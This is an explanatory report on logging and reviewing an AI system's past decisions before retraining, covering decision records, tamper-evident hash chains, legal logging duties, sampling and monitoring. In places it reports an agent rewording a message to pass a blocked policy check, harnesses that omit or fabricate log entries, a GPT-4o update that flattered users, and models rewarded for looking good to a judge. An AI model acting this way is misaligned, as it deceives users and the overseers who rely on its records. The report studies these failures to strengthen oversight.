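# Reviewing an AI System's Past Decisions Before Retraining It

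## What it means to review past decisions before retraining

An AI system can keep a record of each decision it makes. Before its developers retrain it, people or other AI models can go through those records, work out which decisions were wrong and why, and use their conclusions in the next round of training. Reviewing past decisions before retraining means doing this as a regular step between versions of the system.

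The part of the system that makes decisions is a model, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, a program shows the model examples of good outputs, or scores the outputs it produces, and adjusts the weights to make good outputs more likely. Once the model is deployed to handle real cases, the weights usually stay fixed, so a model that mishandles a kind of case in January will probably still mishandle it in March unless somebody retrains it.

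Developers retrain for other reasons too. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes the normal workflow as collecting and labelling data, training a system on them and deploying it. He writes that this can go wrong when the world drifts away from the old data, or when the model picks up patterns that held in the data only by accident. The remedy for drift is to keep gathering data during deployment and adjust the model from time to time. Chatbots are adjusted often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in about a year, each with new training.

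A benefits agency might use such a model to process 100,000 claims a month. The model can pay a claim, refuse it or send it to a human inspector. Its policy, the rule by which it picks one of the three, is encoded in its weights, and no official ever wrote it down. One claim comes from a self-employed taxi driver whose earnings were unusually high in December. The model treats December as a normal month and refuses his claim.

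### The cycle

The agency starts by keeping a decision record for every claim. The record contains the information the model had, the action it took, the model version, and what followed, such as an appeal or an overpayment discovered later. All the records from a period of use make up the decision log. Each record must contain enough information for an outsider to judge the decision, a quality that legal scholars call reviewability.

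Somebody then has to choose which records to review, because an agency with enough spare staff to review them all would have little need for the model. If a careful review took half an hour, going through all 100,000 records would take 50,000 hours a month, the full-time work of more than 300 people.

The reviewers then judge the decision, and this step differs most from routine data collection. In a deliberative review they weigh reasons and write them down, whereas a quick rating would record only approval or disapproval. Their verdict covers whether the decision was right, what the model should have done, and why. In the driver's case, they might conclude that the decision was wrong and that the claim should have gone to an inspector, because one month is a poor guide to a self-employed person's yearly income. Reviewers can spend much longer on a decision than the model did. Kumar (2016),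 in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, quotes Christiano as saying that a good evaluation could take several hours for a decision that a machine made in one second. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano adds that because the feedback can arrive long after the decision, a whole group of people could give it, or in the extreme case a democracy.

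The agency now trains a new version on the verdicts, a step called reflective retraining. This produces a candidate model, while the deployed model, whose decisions are in the log, continues to handle claims. Training on the raw log would have taken less work, but it would have treated the refusal of the driver's claim as an example of how to handle similar claims. Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, write that neural networks "learn to repeat what has been done, not what ought to be done". They also cite Amazon's recruiting tool, which learned from earlier hiring decisions and discriminated by gender for technical jobs. The verdicts are meant to show the new version what ought to be done, but how well they do this depends on the reviewers' judgment.

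The developers then test the candidate. One way to do this is to replay situations from the log, including the driver's, and see what it does. They also have to check whether it has got worse elsewhere, since a model that has become better with taxi drivers may have become worse with pensioners. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a system that forecasts pharmaceutical sales, sensibly treats a retrained model as a candidate and never as an automatic replacement. Reviewers compare the candidate with the current model, check whether it has got worse in important segments, and record who approved the release and on what conditions.

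The same design covers going back to an older version. Developers must keep the old model file together with a record of how the surrounding software defined and prepared its inputs, because the model depends on both. A rollback also doesn't erase forecasts that other people have already used, so somebody has to issue a correction. Similarly, however good the benefits agency's retrained model is, the agency's decision to refuse the driver stands until an official reopens his case.

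### Practices that look similar

Approval before an action catches a bad decision in time to stop it. Seth Herd, who writes about the safety of agents built from language models, has proposed that such an agent pass its plans to a fresh copy of the model before it acts. The copy answers questions such as how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be. If the predicted harm passes a threshold, the agent drops the plan or asks a human. A fresh copy has not been through the reasoning that led to the plan, so it is less likely to repeat any mistakes in it. To save money, less important decisions can get a less thorough review.

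In Herd's scheme, the review changes the agent's next action but not its weights. When a reader asked whether the reviewer's judgement would feed into training, Herd said it would not. He hoped developers would keep reinforcement learning (training by reward) out of the loop, because it brings back all the trouble of optimising a goal that nobody has defined carefully. This is a real objection to reflective retraining, which turns reviewers' judgements into a training target. However, the later review has the benefit of hindsight. The agency's reviewers can look up whether the driver appealed and won, whereas Herd's reviewer has to predict consequences.

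Live monitoring also works on single cases, with a person watching the outputs as they appear. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that came out of a seminar on human oversight, distinguishes this real-time oversight from systemic oversight. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is exercising real-time oversight. Systemic oversight often uses aggregate data from days or weeks and aims to prevent future harm, as when a designer watches a model's behaviour drift over many tasks and eventually retrains it. Some faults are visible only across many cases. An inspector who stops one bad refusal sees only that driver's case, and somebody has to add up the cases to find that the model refuses self-employed people far more often than employees on the same income. Reviewing before retraining is a kind of systemic oversight, but reviewers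 also read single cases closely, so they need both the totals and the individual files.

Training on raw user ratings changes a model's weights without anyone first judging whether its decisions were good. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users as an additional reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company thought that several changes had combined to cause this, so the clicks were probably not the only cause, but it acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers from users were good, and later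 called that the wrong decision. Clicks also don't record why a user liked or disliked an answer. If the benefits agency trained its model on how satisfied claimants were, the model would drift towards paying everybody.

The word "reflection" causes the most confusion, because research on AI agents already uses it for a process that does not retrain the model. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, often with tools. After a failed attempt, many agents write a note on what went wrong and read it before trying again. This changes the prompt, the text that goes into the model, but not the model's weights. According to *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), learning through the prompt avoids the heavy computation of retraining, needs only a few experiences, and lets people read what the agent has accumulated. The paper's experiments train a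 second model to write more useful notes and keep the acting model's weights fixed. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) states that methods applied only while a model is in use can draw out reflective behaviour it already has, but they do not give it new reflective abilities.

*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) trains an agent on the explanations it writes after an attempt. Earlier work had mainly used such reflections as context for another try or to find better solutions. This is the closest work in the agent literature to reflective retraining, and the main difference is that the agent reviews its own attempts.

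### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a machine that reflects on its own conduct is older than these agents, and Lewis and Sarkadi trace it to accounts of human reflection. Socrates spoke of a daemon, an inner signal that sometimes held him back from an action but never proposed one. The educational theorist David Kolb described learning as a cycle in which a person has an experience, evaluates it in context, forms a general concept from it and tests that concept. The benefits agency's cycle is much the same, with the log as the experience and the candidate model as the test.

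Lewis and Sarkadi use this material to sketch a design for reflective agents in four tiers. An agent in the lowest tier has models of itself and of others, predicts what would happen if it acted, and can block the action. The second tier adds learning from new experience, the third adds proposing alternative courses of action, and the fourth adds reworking what the agent has already learnt. Two of the loops in the design bear directly on reviewing past decisions. One runs from an intended action to reflective reasoning and back, and stops the action, much as Socrates' daemon did. The other informs the learning part of the agent that an action was stopped, so that the agent avoids the situation in future.

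Reflective retraining resembles the loop into learning in Lewis and Sarkadi's design, but they want the agent itself to reflect while it works. At the agency, people do the reflecting in an office weeks later, and the model need not take part. Lewis and Sarkadi's design is also a sketch, with no working system. Their 2023 complaint that mainstream AI lacked reflection altogether is less true of today's agents.

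No established method is called reflective retraining, but its parts appear separately under other names. The closest early version is probably an example that Kumar reports from Christiano's work. A phone alerts its owner to a calendar event during a call. Because this situation is unlike earlier ones, the phone cannot determine whether interrupting was a good idea, so it sends a transcript of its decisions to an evaluator at the company that makes the software. The evaluator studies the transcript, asks the owner how he felt about the alert, and decides whether such interruptions are desirable. That judgement is then used to train the phone. The example includes recording, selecting, judging and retraining, but not testing the new version before release.

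In Christiano's related idea, described in *Human in counterfactual loop*, the system predicts what a human would say about every decision but actually asks one in only a tiny, random share of cases. His illustrative figure is 0.001 percent, which would be one claim a month at the benefits agency. He thought so little supervision was plausible only for a system that already understood people well, and that a weaker one might have to consult them regularly.

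*Consent-Based RL*, a more recent and related proposal posted on a forum, has an earlier copy of a model inspect recorded attempts and approve them before developers train on them. One reader replied that this rewards the model for always looking good to the judge. This objection is similar to Herd's worry about training towards a badly defined goal, and it also applies to human judges.

### The argument in five premises

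The case for the practice is that people improve by reviewing their mistakes, and developers can review an AI system's mistakes on its behalf. This argument depends on five things all being true. If the agency reviewed the wrong thousand claims, for example, it would gain little even if every verdict were correct.

1. The record is complete and true enough for a reviewer to tell what happened.
2. The bad decisions are among those that somebody reviews.
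3. The reviewers judge them correctly.
4. The verdicts change the next model in the way the reviewers intended, and developers can check this before release.
5. The recorded past is informative about the decisions that the next model will have to make.

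## What a decision record must contain

The case for reviewing past decisions assumes that the record is complete and accurate enough for a reviewer to tell what happened. Nearly all software keeps some kind of log, but the benefits agency would need more than an ordinary event log to review a decision. For the taxi driver's claim, such a log would show that a request arrived at 10:42, that the model ran for two seconds, that the program wrote "refused" to the database and that no error occurred. An engineer could use those lines to confirm that the software worked, but a reviewer couldn't judge the refusal from them because they leave out the driver's earnings, the rule the model applied and the other actions it could have taken.

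*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries a database. The log records that the query took place, but not its content or the data that came back. The paper calls such an action covered but not recoverable. It also proves that if checking a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, nobody can tell from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many events the log holds. For example, if the agency requires an inspector to approve every refusal above a certain sum, but the log has no field for approvals, reviewers can't tell from it whether an inspector approved any of them.

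### A record of one refused claim

Assume that the agency's model can read documents and query the tax office's database. A full decision record for the driver might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and time | Claim 48213, 14 January, 10:42:07 |
| Input as seen | Self-employed taxi driver; December earnings €4,100; January to November not obtained |
| Retrieved documents | Earnings rule, version 12; driver's bank statement for December |
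| Model and instructions | Model version 7; instruction text version 31 |
| Options available | Pay, refuse, send to an inspector |
| Action | Model proposed refusal; software issued refusal letter |
| Propensity | Refuse 0.81, inspector 0.12, pay 0.07 |
| Tool calls | Tax office, December: €4,100. Tax office, January to November: no reply, no second attempt |
| Human intervention | None before the letter went out |
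| Later outcome | Driver appealed on 2 February; appeals office overturned the refusal on 20 March |

The input has to be a copy of what the model had on 14 January, because the driver's file keeps changing. A reviewer who opens the live file in April will find a full year of earnings and a successful appeal, and may blame the model for ignoring figures it never received. Full copies aren't always practical. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that documents and tool outputs can be large, sensitive or liable to change. It also recommends separating evidence withheld under a policy from evidence the system never captured. An unexplained blank for January to November could mean that the driver earned nothing, a privacy rule hid the figures or nobody obtained them.

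The list of retrieved documents shows a reviewer which version of the rules the model read. If the agency had amended the earnings rule on 1 January and the search tool still returned the old version, the search tool would be at fault. Retraining the model on the verdict would then penalize it for correctly applying the rule it was given. Documents can also contain instructions, such as a hidden line in an uploaded letter that tells the model to approve the claim. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore includes a field for where each instruction came from. With that field, a reviewer doesn't have to read the transcripts of every agent that handled the task to find out why one of them acted.

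Without the version numbers, reviewers can't tell whether a mistake came from the model now in use. The instruction text needs its own version number because an official can change thousands of decisions by rewording one sentence of it, without retraining the model. Version numbers also make replay possible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes replay from asking a model afterwards for a reason, which the model may invent.

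The options matter because the best action may not have been available. If the inspectors' queue was full on 14 January and the software had disabled referrals to inspectors, the model could only pay or refuse the claim. The verdict that the claim should have gone to an inspector would then be a criticism of the queue rather than the model's choice. The propensities record how strongly the model favoured each option, and statisticians use them to estimate how a different policy would have done on the same claims. The agency should save them when the decision is made, because recovering them later requires the old model, the exact input and the same settings.

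The failed query to the tax office is probably the most useful line in the driver's record. It shows that the model asked for the earlier months, got no reply and decided anyway. With that line, a reviewer can draw the narrow lesson that the model shouldn't refuse a claim while a query is outstanding, rather than concluding that it treats one month as typical of a year. Nian and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewords the message and gets a human's approval. If the log holds only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent tried to get round the check.

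When a human intervenes in a decision, the record needs to show what they did and why, not just that someone intervened. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) gives a worked example in which a system labels a fault in an air-handling unit. The system first scored a faulty sensor at 0.91 and a faulty linkage at 0.84. A human reviewer struck out one argument for the sensor, because the evidence behind it did not cover that unit's serial number, and added that replacing the sensor had not fixed the fault. The sensor's score fell to -1.02, and the reviewer approved the linkage label. The record holds both sets of scores, each step the reviewer took and the reason for it. If it held only the final label, developers would credit the system with the reviewer's judgement and might train the next version on it as a success.

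The outcome should come from somebody other than the model. *Claim Laundering* (2026) distinguishes between a logged action, which shows that an agent attempted something, a claim of success, and what an observer can see in the environment. "Refusal letter sent" is a logged action, and the driver may never have received the letter. The agency can get the facts from the appeals office and the post. Outcomes also arrive late, so the agency has to add each one as a new entry linked to the original, which it leaves unchanged.

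Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI adds one more field that suits reflective retraining, which records whether anyone has used the record to retrain a model. If a verdict turns out to be wrong a year later, the agency can find the model versions trained on it.

Designers disagree about whether to keep the reasoning trace, the text that a model writes while working towards a decision. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that deliberately omits it and stores eight other kinds of information about each action, from what the model proposed to what changed as a result. The paper argues that reasoning traces differ between providers and versions, that they raise privacy and property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log them. Other guidance for developers recommends recording the traces, including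 plans that the agent rejected. A trace can help a reviewer find the moment when a decision went wrong, though it may not truthfully describe how the model decided.

Two experiments suggest how much the extra fields help. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and searched for them. A text search for safety checks in a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search on the proper field returned only the right entry. In *DNative-Twin*, Pang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used 300 planted cases to test how well a review could find unresolved differences between a decision and its replay. The review found none of them with only the graph of the decision, two-thirds when the record also included the conditions for the replay, and all of them when it also included the results of checks. These gains are large, but the researchers knew which fields would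 reveal the faults because they had planted them, whereas an agency has to choose its fields before it knows what will go wrong.

### Causes outside the single decision

The driver may have been refused because an official decided years earlier that the model should assess income month by month, and nothing in the driver's record would show this. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, built the idea of reviewability around this problem. They argue that research on accountability has focused too narrowly on models and how to explain them, when the trouble often starts in a system's purpose, its designers' assumptions or the way an organisation uses it.

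Cobbe and colleagues start from English administrative law, the law by which courts supervise public bodies. Courts mostly ask whether an official reached a decision properly, not whether it was the best decision. The official must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, must not rely on false facts, and can't hand the decision over entirely to someone else. There is no general duty to give reasons. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a reviewer can check whether an automated system meets most of these requirements without understanding how the model works inside, by examining which factors the designers selected, what data they trained the model on and what data went into the decision.

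They divide the life of a system into four stages, each with its own records:

- Commissioning covers the definition of the problem, the assessment of likely effects and the purchase of components. At the agency, these records would show who chose monthly income and why.
- Model building covers collecting and preparing data, training and testing.
- Decision-making covers deployment, use and consequences. The decision record belongs here.
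- Investigation covers audits and the disclosure of information to outsiders, including who has looked at the records.

The record of the decision-making stage must show what actually happens, because written procedures and daily practice tend to differ. For example, an agency's manual might require an official to check each large refusal, while the log's timestamps show that officials spent four seconds on each.

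Cobbe and colleagues are equally firm that organisations should not record everything. They want information to be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the people who will use it. Indiscriminate logging takes a lot of storage, endangers privacy and can make important facts hard to find. This advice is sound for reports to a regulator or the driver, whose needs are fairly predictable. It is harder to follow in a review that looks for unknown faults, because the field that explains a new kind of mistake may be one nobody thought relevant. The agency could store detailed records under tight access controls and show each reviewer only a readable part of them, but the more it stores, the greater the privacy risk.

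Guidance on AI agents calls a closely related aim auditability, meaning that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions both while it runs and afterwards. Under this guidance, the agent's developer builds logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, and the organisation that deploys the agent protects the log from tampering and sets up alerts. When agents from different suppliers work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them must keep their records linked. The log also needs guarding because it holds claimants' personal data and attracts attackers.

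Nian and colleagues break auditability into five questions that an auditor must be able to answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They treat the last question as the foundation for the others. The fields in the driver's record are of little use if anyone at the agency can quietly rewrite them after he appeals.

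### Making later edits visible

The standard protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same hash as the first.

1. The agency writes the driver's record and computes its hash.
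2. It copies that hash into the next claimant's record before computing the hash of that one, which therefore depends on both records.
3. It repeats this for every later record. If *r* is the content of a record and *H* the hash function, each new hash is *H*(*r*, previous hash).
4. Someone later changes the driver's record from "refused" to "sent to an inspector". An auditor recomputes its hash, compares it with the copy in the next record and finds that they differ.

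An insider could recompute every hash from that point on and produce a new chain with no breaks. To guard against this, the agency can give a recent hash to an outside body, for instance by sending it to the national audit office every evening. The insider would then also have to alter the audit office's copy. Nobody can read the claims from the hash, so the agency can share it without disclosing anyone's earnings.

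Bindschaedler and colleagues tested such a system by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the final event, which has no successor to hold its hash. The researchers fixed this by sealing the events in batches, each with a hash for the whole batch. An operator could still keep two internally consistent logs and show a different one to each auditor. The researchers detected this only after publishing the batch hashes on a public blockchain, where everybody sees the same value. A benefits agency can probably do without the blockchain. The researchers write that a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and that cheaper services may be preferable when the parties already agree on an auditor.

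The full system adds little computing time or storage. In the same tests, it took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and stored 512 bytes per event instead of 272. If each of the agency's 100,000 monthly claims produced ten events, the full system would need under a minute of computing and about half a gigabyte a month, though copies of the claimants' documents would take up much more space. Most of these measurements come from simulated work on a single computer. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a different system, which includes both logging each tool call and checking it against policy before it runs. Neither delay would be noticeable, because a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond.

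### What an intact chain cannot prove

A hash chain protects an entry only after it is written, so it protects false entries as well as true ones. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent's harness, the program that calls tools for the model and writes the record. They made the harness omit the model's reply from the record in 14 runs and, in another 14, insert a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

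*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that an auditor who sees only the submitted log entries, signatures and hashes can't tell whether a system left out a forbidden action, because they would all be the same if the action had never occurred. One authenticated action, together with a complete list of what the system had permission to do, can prove a breach, but no number of innocent entries can prove that there wasn't one.

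Records can also omit things by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing for this reason, or because the harness had rejected an argument, in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Of the 365 unaltered records they checked, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent. A rate of 9 percent is tolerable for spotting broad patterns in a log, but it is a serious problem when a reviewer has to judge one particular case, because nothing in a defective record shows that it is defective.

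Careful reading did not reliably distinguish altered records from originals. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, trying to keep the changes plausible, and gave the altered and original copies to three AI models. The model that best told them apart flagged 49 percent of the altered copies and 5 percent of the originals. Another flagged 85 percent of the altered copies, but also 42 percent of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 percent of the altered copies and 10 percent of the originals.

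The remedy that worked was a second record from a different writer, a ledger, kept outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. The researchers compared the two records by fixed rules, counting anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the original record as a fabrication. On runs for which they had settled the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In a further test on five record formats, it caught 109 of 115.

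These were short programming tasks in an environment the researchers controlled, so the exact rates may not apply to other work. The principle still applies, but few systems follow it. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, although they relied on AI models to read the code. The benefits agency is in a better position than most because other institutions already record the same events. The tax office's server keeps its own log of queries, and the bank has a record of which claims the agency paid. The agency could also number every claim in the post room, before the model receives it, and look for numbers that have no decision record.

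Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that their recorder can't guarantee completeness, because it doesn't capture actions that bypass it. They suggest that special hardware could one day prove to outsiders that the recording software was running unaltered. Reconstructing a missing log afterwards is a poor substitute. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote what. With all identifying labels removed, the method attributed 21 to 25 percent of the text correctly, compared with 4 percent or less for the alternatives. That is still too inaccurate for an official to base a verdict on.

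### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records should help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on the market and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers, such as the agency. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

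Six months would have been long enough for the driver, whose appeal took about two months. It would be too short for an overpayment that the agency discovers at the end of the tax year. An agency that deleted its logs as soon as the law allowed would lose many records before it learned how the decisions had turned out.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and delayed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the agency's model, now start on 2 December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for the systems that Annex I of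 the Act covers, which are mainly AI components of regulated products such as machinery.

Even when Article 12 applies, a company could comply with a much less detailed record than the driver's. For remote biometric identification, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. For other systems, the article states only general purposes for logging. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* objects that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a dispute or who would have to write them. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which could supply some of that detail.

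UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems in cars, requires a recorder that logs the time whenever the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can use these entries to establish whether the person or the car was in control before a crash, but not to judge whether the car should have braked earlier, because the required entries don't include what its cameras saw or what else it could have done.

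### Limits on keeping and reusing records

However, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, and may not reuse them for an incompatible purpose. The agency collected the driver's earnings to decide his claim. Training a model on them is a further use, for which the agency needs a legal justification even if it may lawfully keep the file. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, with exceptions, such as when the law requires the organisation to keep them.

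Deleting a record breaks the hash chain, just as tampering does. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by storing the sensitive content elsewhere in encrypted form and keeping only hashes and basic facts, such as the time, in the chain. To erase a record, the operator destroys its key, which leaves the chain intact. The system can regenerate a record's key from the key to its whole batch, so the operator also has to replace or destroy the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies the regulation in every country. The same encryption lets an auditor open three records out of a thousand without seeing the rest.

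Destroying a key does not affect a model already trained on the record. The agency could use the retraining field to find out which model versions were trained on it, but removing one claim's influence from a model's weights is far harder than deleting a file.

Courts can also override a deletion policy. In May 2025 a judge in *New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. It had to keep saving new conversations until that September. The order concerned evidence for the lawsuit and gave OpenAI no new permission to train on the conversations. A developer may therefore hold a large archive of past decisions that it has no right to use for reflective retraining.

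Users of consumer chatbots often decide how long their records are kept. In August 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began asking its consumer users whether it could train on their conversations. It said it would keep conversations for up to five years if the user agreed, and for 30 days if not. This kind of choice determines whether reviewers will still have the record when a late outcome arrives, and also whose cases they see. If the agency gave claimants the same choice, people with complicated or embarrassing finances might refuse more often than others, and the model's mistakes about them would be missing from the log.

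## Choosing which decisions to review

A complete record of the taxi driver's refused claim doesn't help until someone reads it. The agency can review only a few thousand of its 100,000 claims a month, so it needs to pick ones that include the bad decisions.

### Random, targeted and stratified samples

The simplest method is to draw claims at random. If reviewers find mistakes in 2 percent of a random sample, roughly 2 percent of the month's decisions were wrong, and the estimate gets more precise as the sample grows. But at this rate, reviewers read 49 sound decisions for every bad one.

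Targeted selection picks claims that look likely to be wrong, such as those where the claimant appealed, the sum was large or the model was nearly undecided. Reviewers find more errors per hour this way if they choose a good signal. The driver's appeal would have brought his claim to a reviewer, but a search for undecided cases would have missed it, because the model gave refusal a propensity of 0.81. Selection can also take into account how serious a mistake would be. In *Synthesizing training data*, a post about producing artificial training cases, Christiano suggests favouring cases where the importance of the mistake multiplied by the probability of the situation is high, and the same rule would suit a review.

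The error rate in a targeted sample applies only to that sample. If the appeals office overturns 40 percent of the refusals it reviews, the agency can't conclude that 40 percent of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Hardly anybody appeals against an overpayment, so a review of appeals would miss nearly all overpayments.

A stratified sample combines the two methods. The agency divides the log into groups, called strata, and draws claims at random within each, taking a larger share from the groups where it expects trouble. Suppose it reviews 500 claims from each of three groups and counts every mistake, however small:

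| Group | Claims in log | Reviewed | Errors found | Claims each review represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of self-employed people | 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Other refusals | 15,000 | 500 | 15 | 30 | 450 |
| Payments and referrals | 80,000 | 500 | 5 | 160 | 800 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,500 | 70 | | 1,750 |

The reviewers found errors in 70 of 1,500 claims, or 4.7 percent. This is far higher than the rate for the whole log because they deliberately read so many risky claims. To correct for this, the agency weights each group by its size. If a group has *N* claims and reviewers find *e* errors in *n* of them, the group has an estimated *N* × *e*/*n* errors. Adding up the groups gives an estimated 1,750 errors, or 1.75 percent of all claims.

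Payments and referrals have the highest weighted estimate of errors, although reviewers found the fewest errors there. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on five cases. Another sample could easily have included two or nine, which would change the estimate to 320 or 1,440.

Weighting works only if every claim had some chance of selection and the agency knows that chance. Weighting cannot correct for a group that reviewers never sampled. The agency should therefore record each claim's chance of selection when it draws the sample.

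### Rare, serious errors

Suppose the model decides 100,000 claims a month and makes a serious error, such as cutting off a family's only income, in ten of them. If the agency reviews 3,000 of those claims at random, each error has a 97 percent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the sample contains none of the ten is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent. At half an hour per claim, the reviewers would spend 1,500 hours a month and see no serious errors in most months.

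A random sample with no errors still puts an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random reviews would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the limit at the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. That value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and this approximation is called the rule of three. After 3,000 reviews with no serious errors, the limit is 0.1 percent, or 100 serious errors a month, which is ten times the real number. The agency would need 30,000 such reviews to lower the limit to 1 in 10,000.

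The agency could also combine its monthly samples. A year of them would contain 36,000 reviews and, on average, between three and four serious errors. But the total describes a single model only if the agency hasn't retrained it during that year.

### Counterfactual oversight

In blog posts from about 2015, Christiano proposed using random selection to control a system as well as to measure it, and called the method counterfactual oversight. This is the arrangement from the first section, in which a system predicts human verdicts and only rarely asks for one. At the benefits agency, the model would take the action with the best predicted verdict. A program would then randomly send a small share of claims to a reviewer, in a way the model can't predict. The model would train on the reviewer's verdicts to improve its predictions.

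Reviewers select claims at random after the model has acted, so any claim might be reviewed. According to Christiano's account on Arbital, this means the reviewed cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a model that behaves well on them must also behave well elsewhere. A fixed rule for choosing cases doesn't guarantee this. If reviewers always read refusals of claims above €5,000, training could make the model careful with those but not with smaller ones.

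In his Arbital description of the human in the counterfactual loop, Christiano also suggested a way to test whether a model predicts verdicts well enough. Developers would record the context of some decisions, have people deliberate over them at length, and compare how well a model and a human predict their conclusions. If the model does better, he thinks the objection to automating those decisions becomes much weaker.

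The guarantee applies to average behaviour, though, and random review corrects rare mistakes slowly. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano calculates that if reviewers see 1 percent of decisions, a model makes 99 bad decisions on average before one is reviewed and corrected. If all ten of the agency's monthly serious errors had the same cause, the first correction would take about ten months. At Christiano's illustrative review rate of 0.001 percent, it would take more than 800 years.

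Christiano's extreme example is a system that must say whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. An evaluator asks the same question about each half of the range, checks that the answers are consistent, picks one half at random and repeats the process until one number remains, which a person can check by hand. If the system is wrong about a single number, its overall answer is wrong, but the check reaches that number only once in 8,000 attempts. Christiano considers such delays in finding errors the main reason to review a sizeable share of decisions. He also wanted a way to direct attention to the cases most likely to be surprising.

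*Synthesizing training data* describes one possible method, in which developers train a second model to distinguish cases used in training from new ones. When the second model assigns a probability above 99 percent to a case being new, the system stops and warns the user. The agency could send such claims to reviewers instead. Christiano noticed that this simple version would reject too many cases, because any case containing today's date would look new.

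Counterfactual oversight also assumes that the model never stops learning. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, the AI safety writer Wei Dai (2019) lists this among the method's essential features and warns that a model might perform very badly while it adjusts to a change. The agency's model doesn't learn continuously, because its weights stay fixed between versions.

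### Screening every decision

Another way to find rare errors is to have a model check every decision and pass the suspicious ones to reviewers. Suppose this model catches 90 percent of serious errors and wrongly flags 1 percent of sound decisions. It would catch nine of the month's ten serious errors but also flag about 1,000 of the 99,990 other claims. Less than 1 percent of the flagged claims would involve a serious error.

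This happens because serious errors have such a low base rate, meaning that they are rare in the log to begin with. If *p* is the base rate, *c* the share of errors that the screener catches and *f* the share of sound decisions that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are real errors is

*cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Raising *c* to 100 percent would add only one real error to the flagged decisions, while cutting *f* to 0.1 percent would reduce the false flags to about 100, so roughly one flag in twelve would be real.

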